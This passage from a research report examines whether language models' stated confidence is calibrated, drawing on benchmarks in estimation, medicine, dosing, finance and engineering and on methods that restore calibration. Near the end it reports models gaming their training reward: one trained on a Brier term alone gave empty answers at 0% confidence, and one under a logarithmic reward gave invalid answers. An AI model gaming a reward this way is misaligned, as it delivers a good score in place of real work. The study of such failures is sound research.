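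Suppose the true value is 130. A range of 90 to 110 has a width of 20 and misses by 20, so it scores 20 + 200 × 20 = 4,020. A range of 60 to 160 contains the value and scores 100. If the true value were 105, the narrow range would score 20 and the wide one would still score 100. Over many questions like these, the narrow range would be better only if it missed by 20 on fewer than one in 50 questions.

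The score is proper because the expected penalty is lowest when a 99% range leaves a 0.5% chance on each side. Raising the upper end by one unit always adds one point for width, but it removes 200 points from the penalty for a miss when the true value lies well above. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of a higher value is more than 1 in 200. The same reasoning applies to the lower end.

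### FermiEval

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) uses this score in FermiEval, a benchmark of rough estimates taken from a school science competition. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The model gives its range as two powers of ten, such as 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴. The benchmark has 500 questions for fitting corrections and 500 for testing.

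The researchers tested small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. On average, their 99% ranges contained the true answer only 65% of the time. Asking for more confidence made little difference. The table shows coverage for GPT-4o-mini's stated ranges and for ranges the researchers built from its token probabilities.

| Requested confidence | Coverage of stated ranges | Coverage from token probabilities |
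|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

To build the second kind of range, the researchers asked the model for a single power of ten and read the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. They added up the powers' probabilities, starting with the most probable, until the total reached the requested confidence, then used the lowest and highest of those powers as the ends of the range. The better coverage shows that the model's probabilities reflected uncertainty that its stated ranges left out. The wider ranges improved the interval score at 95% and 99% confidence but worsened it at 90%.

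Epstein and colleagues hypothesize that coverage stays flat because of a "perception tunnel", in which each range reflects only a random slice of the possibilities that the model has inferred. If the slice contains 65% of the probability, coverage can't rise much above 65%, whatever confidence level the user requests. The coverage figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the models largely ignore the requested percentage and give much the same range each time.

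### Conformal adjustment

Conformal adjustment widens a model's ranges by an amount based on its past errors. First, the user collects questions with known answers and calculates for each one

*s* = the larger of *L* − *y* and *y* − *U*,

where *y* is the true value. This is the distance by which the range missed, or a negative number if the range contained the value. In the earlier example, *s* is 20 for the range of 90 to 110 and −30 for the range of 60 to 160.

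The user then sorts the *n* values of *s*, one per question, in ascending order and picks the one at position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up. For a 99% range and 500 questions, that is the 496th value, or the fifth-largest. The user subtracts this value from the lower end of every new range and adds it to the upper end. If the new questions come from the same source as the old ones, coverage will be at least 99% on average, however poor the original ranges were. A 99% range needs at least 99 questions with known answers, because with fewer the position would be past the end of the list.

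The adjustment brought all three commercial models close to the requested coverage. At the 99% level, it reduced their average interval score from 293 to 119, a 59% reduction. The abstract gives a reduction of 54%, which matches the result for GPT-4o-mini alone.

The adjusted ranges may still be too wide to use. The models state their ranges as powers of ten, and the paper's formula implies that the score uses the same units. If 1% of the adjusted ranges miss the true value, a score of 119 means that either the average range spans at least about 40 powers of ten or the misses are off by at least that much. This is probably largely because the answers range from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰. Errors in dosing or machining are much smaller, so the correction would be too, but the user would have to check how wide the adjusted ranges are as well as how often they contain the true value.

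The method also widens every range by the same amount, whether the question is easy or hard, and guarantees coverage only on average. The dosing model described earlier has five adult prescriptions for every child's, so its ranges could cover 99% of doses overall while covering 99.8% of adult doses and only 95% of children's. A hospital could avoid this by adjusting the ranges for adults and children separately, if it had enough known answers for each group.

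### Whether tuning narrows the ranges

FermiEval doesn't show that preference tuning caused these narrow ranges, because it tested only tuned models, including the three open ones in its appendix. In the paper's tables, "base" means a range without conformal adjustment, not an untuned model.

In theory, RLHF can somewhat narrow ranges built from repeated answers, because it can sharpen a model's probabilities by raising them all to the same power. If the model's numeric answers follow a bell curve, a power of *k* divides their standard deviation by the square root of *k*. With a power of 3.36, as in the earlier example with a β of 0.5, a 99% range that was calibrated before tuning would contain the true value only 84% of the time afterwards. Coverage would fall to 65% only at a power of about 7.6.

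That calculation doesn't apply to a range the model states in words. The width of a stated range depends on what the training data rewarded. A rater might prefer a narrow range because it looks more expert, or a wide one because it looks more honest. To measure the effect of the preference step, researchers could ask the SFT and DPO checkpoints of Tülu 3 or Olmo 3 the same questions and compare the coverage and interval scores of both kinds of range.

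## Evidence from medicine, finance and other costly uses

Studies in professional fields mostly test released models. They show how far a nurse or an accountant can trust a model's confidence, but not how much preference tuning affected it, because they don't measure the base model's calibration. On medical exam questions, the stated confidence of several recent models is fairly accurate. It is much less accurate for dosing decisions and financial calculations.

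### Medical exam questions

In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on about 2,500 official practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. They used the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. GPT-4's answers with an average confidence of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with similar confidence were right only 55% of the time. GPT-4 had been through RLHF, so a tuned model can be close to calibrated at high confidence.

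The researchers also had access to GPT-4's base model, but they compared it with the released version only on accuracy. The base model usually did better. On another set of four-option US exam questions, the base model scored 84.5% and the released version 78.9% with no examples in the prompt. With five examples, they scored 86.1% and 81.4%. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two models' average scores on its own set of exams, so the effect of post-training on accuracy may depend on the subject or the prompt.

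Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) later compared token probabilities with the percentages that models state. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, they gave 2,522 US medical licensing questions to nine tuned models from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google. In every model, AUROC was higher for the probability of the chosen letter (0.70 to 0.87 across models) than for stated confidence (0.51 to 0.70).

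GPT-4o, the most accurate of the nine, got about 277 questions wrong. The figures below, calculated from the published rates, show what would happen if a doctor rechecked every answer that scored below the best cut-off for each signal.

| Signal | Answers to recheck | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | about 970 | 205 | 72 |
| Token probability | about 710 | 241 | 36 |

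With token probabilities, the doctor would check a quarter fewer answers and miss half as many errors. Bentegeac and colleagues chose the cut-offs using the same questions they used to measure these results, so the results would probably be somewhat worse on new questions. The best cut-off for token probability rounds to 100%, so the doctor would need the probabilities to several decimal places.

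GPT-4o's token probabilities are much better for ranking answers than as literal estimates of the chance that an answer is correct. Their Brier score was 0.09, only slightly better than the 0.098 from a constant forecast of 89%, the model's accuracy. Recalibration could therefore improve them considerably. But many customers can't get token probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because their interfaces did not supply them at the time.

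Stated confidence has improved in some newer models. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial models on 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical exam questions. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error (ECE) |
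|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Boie and colleagues calculated ECE separately for each specialty and averaged the results. With only 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.02 to 0.04 by chance, so the two best models may be better calibrated than they appear.

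The average also hides large differences between specialties. Across the six models, mean ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Boie and colleagues did not control for the difficulty or style of the questions, so the subject may not be the cause. A hospital would still need to test a model on the kinds of questions it would ask.

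### Confident errors and missing answers

A low ECE is most useful if it comes with few confident errors. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, counted such errors for five models on 500 MedMCQA questions. GPT-5 got 86 questions wrong but stated a confidence of 80% or more on only 17 of them. GPT-4o got 108 wrong and was that confident on 90. A rule that sent answers below 80% to a doctor would catch four fifths of GPT-5's errors but only a sixth of GPT-4o's. It would also send the doctor many of GPT-5's correct answers, since its average confidence was only 81%.

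The researchers then warned the models in the prompt that clinical details might be missing. The strongest warning lowered GPT-5's average confidence by about one percentage point and GPT-4o's by less than two. The questions had not changed, so a well-informed model had little reason to lower its confidence.

In a harder test, Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option 19% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. But GPT-5 stated high confidence in 93 of its wrong choices, compared with 214 for GPT-4o. The replacement option described the problem poorly, because the question still contained enough information and only the correct option was missing. A model that detected this might have picked the nearest remaining option and lowered its confidence.

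Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. ECE can never be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, yet the paper gives GPT-4o an ECE of 0.119 and a difference of 0.125. In the test with missing answers, it reports more confident errors for a Llama model than total errors. Discrepancies of this size are too small to explain the contrast between GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and Boie and colleagues found a similar contrast in ECE.

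### Dosing decisions

*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the nurse's problem. Its benchmark, DoseBench, has 230 questions from adults about paracetamol and ibuprofen, most taken from Reddit. The model has to decide whether a dose is allowed, prohibited or impossible to judge from the information given. Two annotators determined the right answers from US product labels and agreed on 222 of the 230.

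Kousar and colleagues asked each of eight models every question five times and took the most common answer. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Prohibited doses approved | Average agreement among five replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 60.5% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 93.6% |

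Someone who answered "no" to every question would score 49.6%. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.6-terra have almost the same accuracy, but GPT-4o-mini approved 55 of the 114 prohibited doses and GPT-5.6-terra approved 17. In one case, GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 milligrams of paracetamol twice a day. It checked the total against a 4,000-milligram daily limit but overlooked the 1,000-milligram limit for a single dose.

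Neither stated confidence nor agreement among replies gave much indication of which answers were wrong. The expected calibration error of stated confidence was between 0.234 and 0.405, and average stated confidence was only modestly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Agreement among replies was an even worse guide to accuracy, exceeding it by 25 to 40 percentage points in every model. Asking GPT-5.6-terra the same question again would usually produce the same answer, whether or not it was right.

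The models may have made some of the errors because they did not have the dose limits on the product labels. The benchmark applies these limits, such as 3,000 milligrams a day for one brand of paracetamol, although the general maximum is 4,000. When Kousar and colleagues put the label information in the prompt, GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy rose to 67.0%, but it still approved 14.9% of the prohibited doses.

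A checklist of things to verify made the models more cautious. With it, GPT-5.4-mini approved no prohibited doses. But its accuracy fell to 30.9% because it called too many questions impossible to judge, and a person would still have to answer those.

### Diagnosis and patient records

Real cases, unlike exam questions, may have missing details and no agreed answer. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared three models with panels of three dermatologists. On 318 cases, the models' average confidence in their first diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 and hardly changed between cases the dermatologists found easy and cases they found hard. A clinic that referred patients to a doctor only when the model's confidence was low would therefore miss many hard cases.

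In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, models explained radiology reports for patients, and their stated confidence was again only weakly correlated with accuracy (at most 0.124). The models presented 88% of their most serious errors with high confidence, ranging from 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok. These are older models, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

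In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to classify whether each change of drugs began a new line of therapy in the real treatment histories of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Clinicians had already determined the correct answers. The model also output a confidence score from 0 to 10 for each decision.

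The model made 56 errors in 780 decisions (7%), but its error rate varied widely by type of decision. It was wrong on 3 of 488 switches to a different class of drug (0.6%) and on 13 of 48 cases in which a patient resumed the same treatment (27%). Clinicians often decide cases of resumed treatment using context that is missing from the record. The overall rate therefore greatly overstates the model's error rate on switches and understates it on resumed treatments.

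Oni and colleagues multiplied the confidences of all the decisions about a patient to get one confidence in the whole history. Patients had about six decisions on average, and six ratings of 9 out of 10 multiply to only 0.53, so cautious ratings on single decisions could make the model look much too unsure about the patient.

The ratings were still somewhat useful for choosing which patients to review. In simulations, clinicians who reviewed patients in random order had to review 82% of them to reduce the share of the cohort with an uncorrected error to 5%. Starting with the patients whose histories had the lowest stated confidence reduced the number to review to 62%. Estimating confidence from how often clinicians had overturned similar decisions reduced it to 45%. If clinicians had known where the errors were, they would have needed to review 30%.

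### Finance, tax and law

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested three small tuned models on about 6,100 financial questions from FinQA, which uses the filings of large US companies. For each question, a model had to find one to three figures in a passage and a table, then calculate a change, a ratio or a share. Wang measured confidence by drawing eight more answers to the same question and checking whether all of them matched the original.

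| Model | Accuracy | Answers with full agreement | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.9% | 82% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.1% | 72% | about 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 36% | 15% |

Full agreement amounts to 100% confidence, but if an accountant accepted only unanimous answers from Qwen, almost one in four would still be wrong. Token probabilities and P(True) did little to find these errors, and the best of them had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.63 among the unanimous answers. A probe that Wang trained on the models' internal activations reached 0.68 to 0.77, but its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when it was trained on one set of financial questions and tested on another.

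If an accountant reviewed the fifth of Qwen's answers that the probe rated most doubtful, they would find 45% of the errors, compared with 37% using P(True). Even with the probe, more than 1,000 of Qwen's roughly 1,840 errors would remain.

Wang's grading accepts any figure within 2% of the right one, which is too lenient for financial accounts. A model that reported revenue of $102 million instead of $100 million would get full credit. Wang also estimates that 4–6% of the grades are wrong, in either direction, so some of the apparent confident errors, especially Llama's, could be grading mistakes. All three models are small, and Wang turned off Qwen's reasoning mode, so larger models that reason first may do much better.

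*TaxCalcBench* (2025), a benchmark from the tax-software company Column Tax, tests whether models can calculate complete US personal tax returns. The models it tested often used the wrong tax tables, made calculation errors or misjudged who was eligible for a benefit. These findings concern accuracy, so they don't show whether the models were less confident about the returns they got wrong. They date from July 2025, before the current models.

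The legal evidence that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite is similarly incomplete. They refer to 2024 tests in which leading models invented court decisions and presented them with complete confidence. A lawyer would also need to know how often a citation given with that confidence is genuine, which can't be worked out from a list of invented cases.

### Engineering

Stated confidence can be informative even when its scale is wrong. *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) asked two models to rate their confidence in their answers to water-engineering questions from 1 to 5. GLM-4-32B was right 74.4% of the time when it gave a 5 and 34.8% of the time when it gave a 4. An engineer who treated a 5 as near certainty would accept a wrong answer about a quarter of the time, but one who knew both rates could use the ratings to decide which answers to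 check. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was close to calibrated at higher ratings and underconfident at lower ones.

These questions tested knowledge, but engineering and laboratory work often calls for a range of values. The closest result comes from Epstein and colleagues, who found that tuned models' 99% ranges on FermiEval contained the true value only 65% of the time. FermiEval tests rough estimation, so this result is weak evidence about instrument readings.

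### Published calibration figures

Customers can't always find calibration figures in a developer's documents. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine included results from many capability and safety tests, but none included calibration figures. The review predates Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

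Models also differ in how often they decline to answer. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions that it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, the additional answers were wrong at least as often as they were right. On such questions, the older model would be better for a user for whom an error does more harm than a right answer does good.

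Some independent benchmarks measure calibration. Scale AI uses models' stated confidence to calculate their calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. This error is roughly the square root of the reliability term in the Brier score. The leaderboard ranks models by accuracy and lists calibration error in a separate column.

*ConfidenceBench* ranks models by Brier score. It tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, each asked three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

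The benchmark includes 50 high-precision mathematics questions in which a single rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on these. Most of the severe overconfidence came from questions about physical arrangements and about exact words in well-known books. This is encouraging for dose calculations, but the mathematics questions state the whole problem clearly and include the right answer among the options.

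A good score on one benchmark does not guarantee calibration elsewhere. Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for first on *ConfidenceBench*, but in Dai and Wang's tests, only 79% of the answers it gave with 100% confidence were correct.

More reasoning may improve calibration. GPT-5's Brier score on *ConfidenceBench* was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. The model was the same at each setting, so its tuning can't explain the difference. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues also found that reasoning models gave more finely graded confidence estimates.

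### Consistency in current models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the newest models keep getting a question right after getting it right once. This is a simpler property than calibration. The benchmark has 136 easy tasks, such as counting objects in a picture or following a rule for rearranging text, each in four slightly different versions. Each model tried every version six times. From these results, the researchers estimated the chance of success on one try, on four tries at the same version, and on 16 tries across all four versions of a task.

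| Model | One try | All four tries | All 16 tries | All 16, mathematical and symbolic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 83.3% |

Astra and Fable differ by about four percentage points on one try and by almost 19 over 16 tries. A hospital that chose between them by ordinary accuracy would underestimate the difference in how often each completes a series of similar tasks without an error.

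The errors are also concentrated on particular prompts. If each of Astra's attempts had an independent 97.8% chance of success, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. Its actual rate is much higher because it nearly always succeeds on most prompts and nearly always fails on a few. It failed all four tries on 2.1% of prompts and had mixed results on only 0.4%. Repeating a question would therefore reveal few of Astra's errors, unless its wrong answers differed. Fable had mixed results on 3.8% of prompts, so repetition would reveal more of its errors.

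These rates don't carry over directly to professional work. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, which makes errors more common than on ordinary easy tasks. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, a problem that matters less for a typed dose calculation. But results on text can depend heavily on settings. At low reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 16 successes on the mathematical and symbolic tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%.

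Kelly and colleagues also used a language model to check whether wrong answers from the 18 models they tested expressed any doubt. It found doubt in 39% of the failed cases for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A second language model gave lower figures but the same order. The researchers did not check the right answers, so Anthropic's models may simply hedge more often whether or not they are right.

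## Trials of methods that restore calibration

If a method restores a tuned model's calibration without lowering its accuracy, the overconfidence was not a necessary tradeoff of tuning. Researchers have tried rescaling the model's probabilities, using the base model's probabilities instead, and training the model further. Most of these methods improve reliability, but fewer improve resolution, which a pharmacist needs to choose which doses to recheck. A method's success doesn't show which stage of training caused the overconfidence, because the same method can correct overconfidence from any source.

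### Rescaling the probabilities

Temperature scaling needs token probabilities and a set of questions with known answers. It doesn't change which answer is most likely, so accuracy stays the same. Anthropic largely corrected the calibration of its RLHF models this way in 2022, and the method still works on newer models. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method on MMLU. Temperature scaling cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.108 to 0.015 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.167 to 0.023 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 0.238 to 0.052 for Gemma 3 27B.

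Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that a temperature that suits one subject may not suit another. Results from Xiao and colleagues, who proposed that preference collapse spreads to exam questions, partly support this. They chose temperatures using a mixture of general, medical and elementary science questions, then applied them to a separate set of school science questions. ECE on the new set fell from 0.085 to 0.022 for Vicuna-7B, but only from 0.133 to 0.116 for Olmo 2 7B. A hospital would do better to choose the temperature using its own dose questions.

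Adaptive temperature scaling replaces the single temperature with a small network that predicts a temperature for each question or token, usually from the model's internal activations. Unlike a single temperature, it can restore lost resolution. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to both adult and children's doses, but is right on 90% of the adult doses and 60% of the children's. If each question has two possible answers, a temperature of 5.4 on the children's doses lowers their confidence to 60%, while a temperature of 1 leaves the adult doses at 90%. The network has to learn to tell the two groups apart, so fitting it takes more questions with known answers than fitting a single temperature does.

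Jin and colleagues retrain the model together with a separate temperature for each token in its vocabulary. Their method, CALM, trains the model on right answers while adjusting the temperatures to spread out its predictions on other questions. Spreading out predictions doesn't require known answers, but it only lowers confidence, so it suits overconfident models and could worsen the calibration of underconfident ones.

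### Borrowing confidence from the base model

The base model's probabilities may contain distinctions that tuning removed. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to recover them in *BaseCal* by having the tuned model write an answer and using the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens as the confidence. This requires the base model's weights but no known correct answers. Another version needs less computation because it uses a linear formula to estimate the base model's final activations from the tuned model's, so the base model doesn't have to process every answer.

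The table shows ECE for the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions and MMLU.

| Questions | Tuned model's own probabilities | BaseCal | Temperature scaling with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.091 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.031 |

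BaseCal helped on every set but left large calibration errors on three. Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than BaseCal in 12 of 15 comparisons across three models and these five sets. A user with even a modest number of known answers would usually do better to fit temperature scaling on them.

Evidence that BaseCal recovers resolution is mixed. On TriviaQA its Brier score was 0.172, almost the same as the 0.170 from temperature scaling, so the base model seems to have separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the tuned model did. On MMLU BaseCal scored 0.147 and temperature scaling scored 0.202. Their ECEs were similar, so the difference suggests a gain in resolution. But another method that changed only the tuned model's temperature scored 0.180 on MMLU, so part of BaseCal's advantage there may come from how the researchers measured confidence.

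*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) presents a method that uses questions without known answers. It finds the temperature at which the tuned model's confidence best matches the base model's, using only questions on which the two models give the same answer. When they disagree, the tuned model may have learned something that the base model hadn't, and copying the base model's low probability would make the tuned model underconfident.

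The paper also adds to the evidence on the preference step. On the medical exam questions in MedMCQA, the Allen Institute for AI's SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.149, while a version trained with both SFT and DPO had 0.252. The borrowed temperature lowered the second figure to 0.054 without changing any answers.

Luo and colleagues' method, DiCal (called Dual-Align in the first version of their paper), also uses the questions on which the models disagree. On these questions, the two models' predictions stay close through the early layers and then split sharply at one layer. From that layer on, DiCal measures how evenly the support for the final answer spreads across the layers. It then chooses a temperature that both brings this measure closer to the base model's and matches the two models' confidence.

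On MMLU, DiCal lowered ECE to 0.029 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.024 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.052 for Gemma 3 27B. The last two figures almost equal those from temperature scaling with known answers. ECE was higher for other sizes of Qwen2.5, at 0.094 for the 7B model and 0.092 for the 32B model. Without known answers, a user couldn't tell how well DiCal had worked. DiCal also produces only a single temperature, so it can do little to restore lost resolution.

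### Retraining on exam questions

Xiao and colleagues retrained four poorly calibrated models that had been through RLHF or DPO, using 3,000 multiple-choice questions labeled with the letters of the correct answers. They then tested the models on 2,000 other questions from the same collections.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE after retraining |
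|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 62.3% | 64.1% | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna-7B | 43.4% | 44.8% | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 62.1% | 66.1% | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.3% | 65.1% | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

After retraining, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 14–20% to 2–7%, and accuracy rose slightly in every model. On the separate school science questions, ECE fell from 8.5–13.3% to 2.2–6.9%. The models also kept most of the benefits of preference tuning. When GPT-4 compared chat replies from before and after retraining, it preferred the retrained model's reply 46–62% of the time. These models' overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was therefore not necessary for accuracy or for writing replies that GPT-4 liked.

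The paper calls the method calibration-aware fine-tuning, but the version in the table is ordinary SFT on the letter of the correct answer. An explicit penalty for calibration error made little difference. The retraining probably works because the loss is computed from the same probability that the test measures, which is also why SFT on task labels worked for Xie and colleagues.

Retraining's advantage over temperature scaling may be smaller than the table suggests. Temperature scaling left Tülu 3 with an ECE of 0.113, but the borrowed temperature gave a closely related model an ECE of 0.054 on MedMCQA, one of the three collections that Xiao and colleagues used. They report neither AUROC nor the Brier score, so their results don't show whether retraining restored any resolution. They also tested calibration only on multiple-choice questions, which are easier to retrain for than doses that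 a model has to calculate and write out.

### Whether high accuracy can rule out calibration

Xiao and colleagues also argue that a model can become too accurate to be perfectly calibrated. They define a threshold, the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero, and call models below it "calibratable" and models above it "non-calibratable". In their account, preference-tuned models are usually below the threshold, but heavier retraining can push them over it.

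By this definition, no model above the threshold can have zero ECE. But a simple construction shows that no model can exceed the threshold, so it is not a real limit. A model that is right on 83% of four-option questions can keep all its answers but give each chosen option a probability of 83% and divide the remaining 17% equally among the other three. Its accuracy is then still 83%, and its ECE is zero.

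The same construction works at any accuracy above 25%, so the threshold is the highest accuracy that any model can reach. The paper's bounds allow this construction because they assume that a model can represent any set of probabilities. The construction needs only a small change to satisfy a stricter version of ECE, which tests the probability of every option. Whenever the model chooses a given letter, it assigns each of the four letters a probability equal to how often that letter is right in those cases.

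The heavier retraining also taught the models to predict the text of the questions. It raised accuracy on the test questions by 17 to 23 percentage points but left ECE between 0.047 and 0.099, even with an explicit penalty for calibration error. On the separate science questions, these models were at most 0.2 points more accurate than the lightly retrained ones, and three of the four were about as accurate or slightly worse. They may have learned patterns specific to the original collections, and such overfitting often causes overconfidence. The paper reports temperature scaling only for the original models, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error scaling would have removed in the retrained ones.

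### Rewarding an honest confidence

Damani and colleagues add a score for stated confidence to the usual right-or-wrong reward. Let *c* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *q* be the stated confidence. The reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% and −0.01 at 10%. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is

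*p* − [(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability *p* that its answer is correct, which gives an expected reward of *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the answer more likely to be correct always has the higher expected reward. If one dose has a 70% chance of being correct and another has a 30% chance, giving the first with 70% confidence has an expected reward of 0.49, and giving the second with 30% confidence has an expected reward of 0.09.

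The reward for correctness is essential. Without it, a model that honestly reports its confidence *p* has an expected reward of −*p*(1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* is 0 or 1, so an answer that is certainly wrong, given at 0% confidence, gets the same reward as one that is certainly right, given at 100%. When Damani and colleagues trained an accurate model on the Brier term alone, it soon gave empty or trivial answers at 0% confidence, which resulted in a perfect ECE and Brier score but zero accuracy.

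Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score can cause the same problem even with the reward for correctness. An honest model then expects

*p* + *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

The expected reward is 0 when *p*, the chance that the answer is right, is 0. It is −0.19 when *p* is 0.5, and above zero only when *p* exceeds about 0.65. If the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, the model can therefore get a higher expected reward by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. A larger reward for correctness narrows the range of *p* where this happens but cannot eliminate it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

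Damani and colleagues showed this in a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next one, but it could also give an invalid answer. With the logarithmic reward, it almost always gave the invalid answer at 0% confidence. With the Brier reward, it was right 34% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. The logarithmic reward did not cause this collapse on questions about sets of documents, where its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier reward. A developer who tests on one dataset might therefore miss a flaw that appears on another.

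### Results in and out of the training domain

The main experiment started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The training questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. The researchers removed at least one necessary document from two thirds of the questions. The last three rows of the table give averages over six other question sets, which cover subjects including arithmetic, science and trivia.

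| Test questions | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | With the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Six other sets | None (base model) | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Six other sets | Right-or-wrong reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Six other sets | With the Brier term | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

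The rise in AUROC matters more than the fall in ECE, because recalibration alone could not have produced the rise. In a separate experiment on mathematics problems, the Brier term similarly raised AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67 and lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. Accuracy was 72.7% with the term and 72.9% without it. Models can therefore gain the accuracy that verifiable-reward training brings without poor resolution in their stated confidence.

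Most of the improvement came from changing the reward, not from instructing the model to analyse its uncertainty. A model given the same instructions but trained on the right-or-wrong reward still had an ECE of 0.34 on HotpotQA. Giving half a point for "I don't know" did not help much either. A model trained that way had an ECE of 0.31 when the researchers made it answer every question. This reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%.

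Calibration was much worse outside the training domain. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the model with the Brier term was right 12% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.24. A constant forecast of 12% would have had a better score of 0.11. A user would still have to test the model's confidence on a new subject before relying on it.

The researchers trained another version of the mathematics model on written analyses of possible errors before reinforcement learning. It had the best calibration of their mathematics models, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without this step. It often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field, so software that reads only that field would have passed on the wrong number. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

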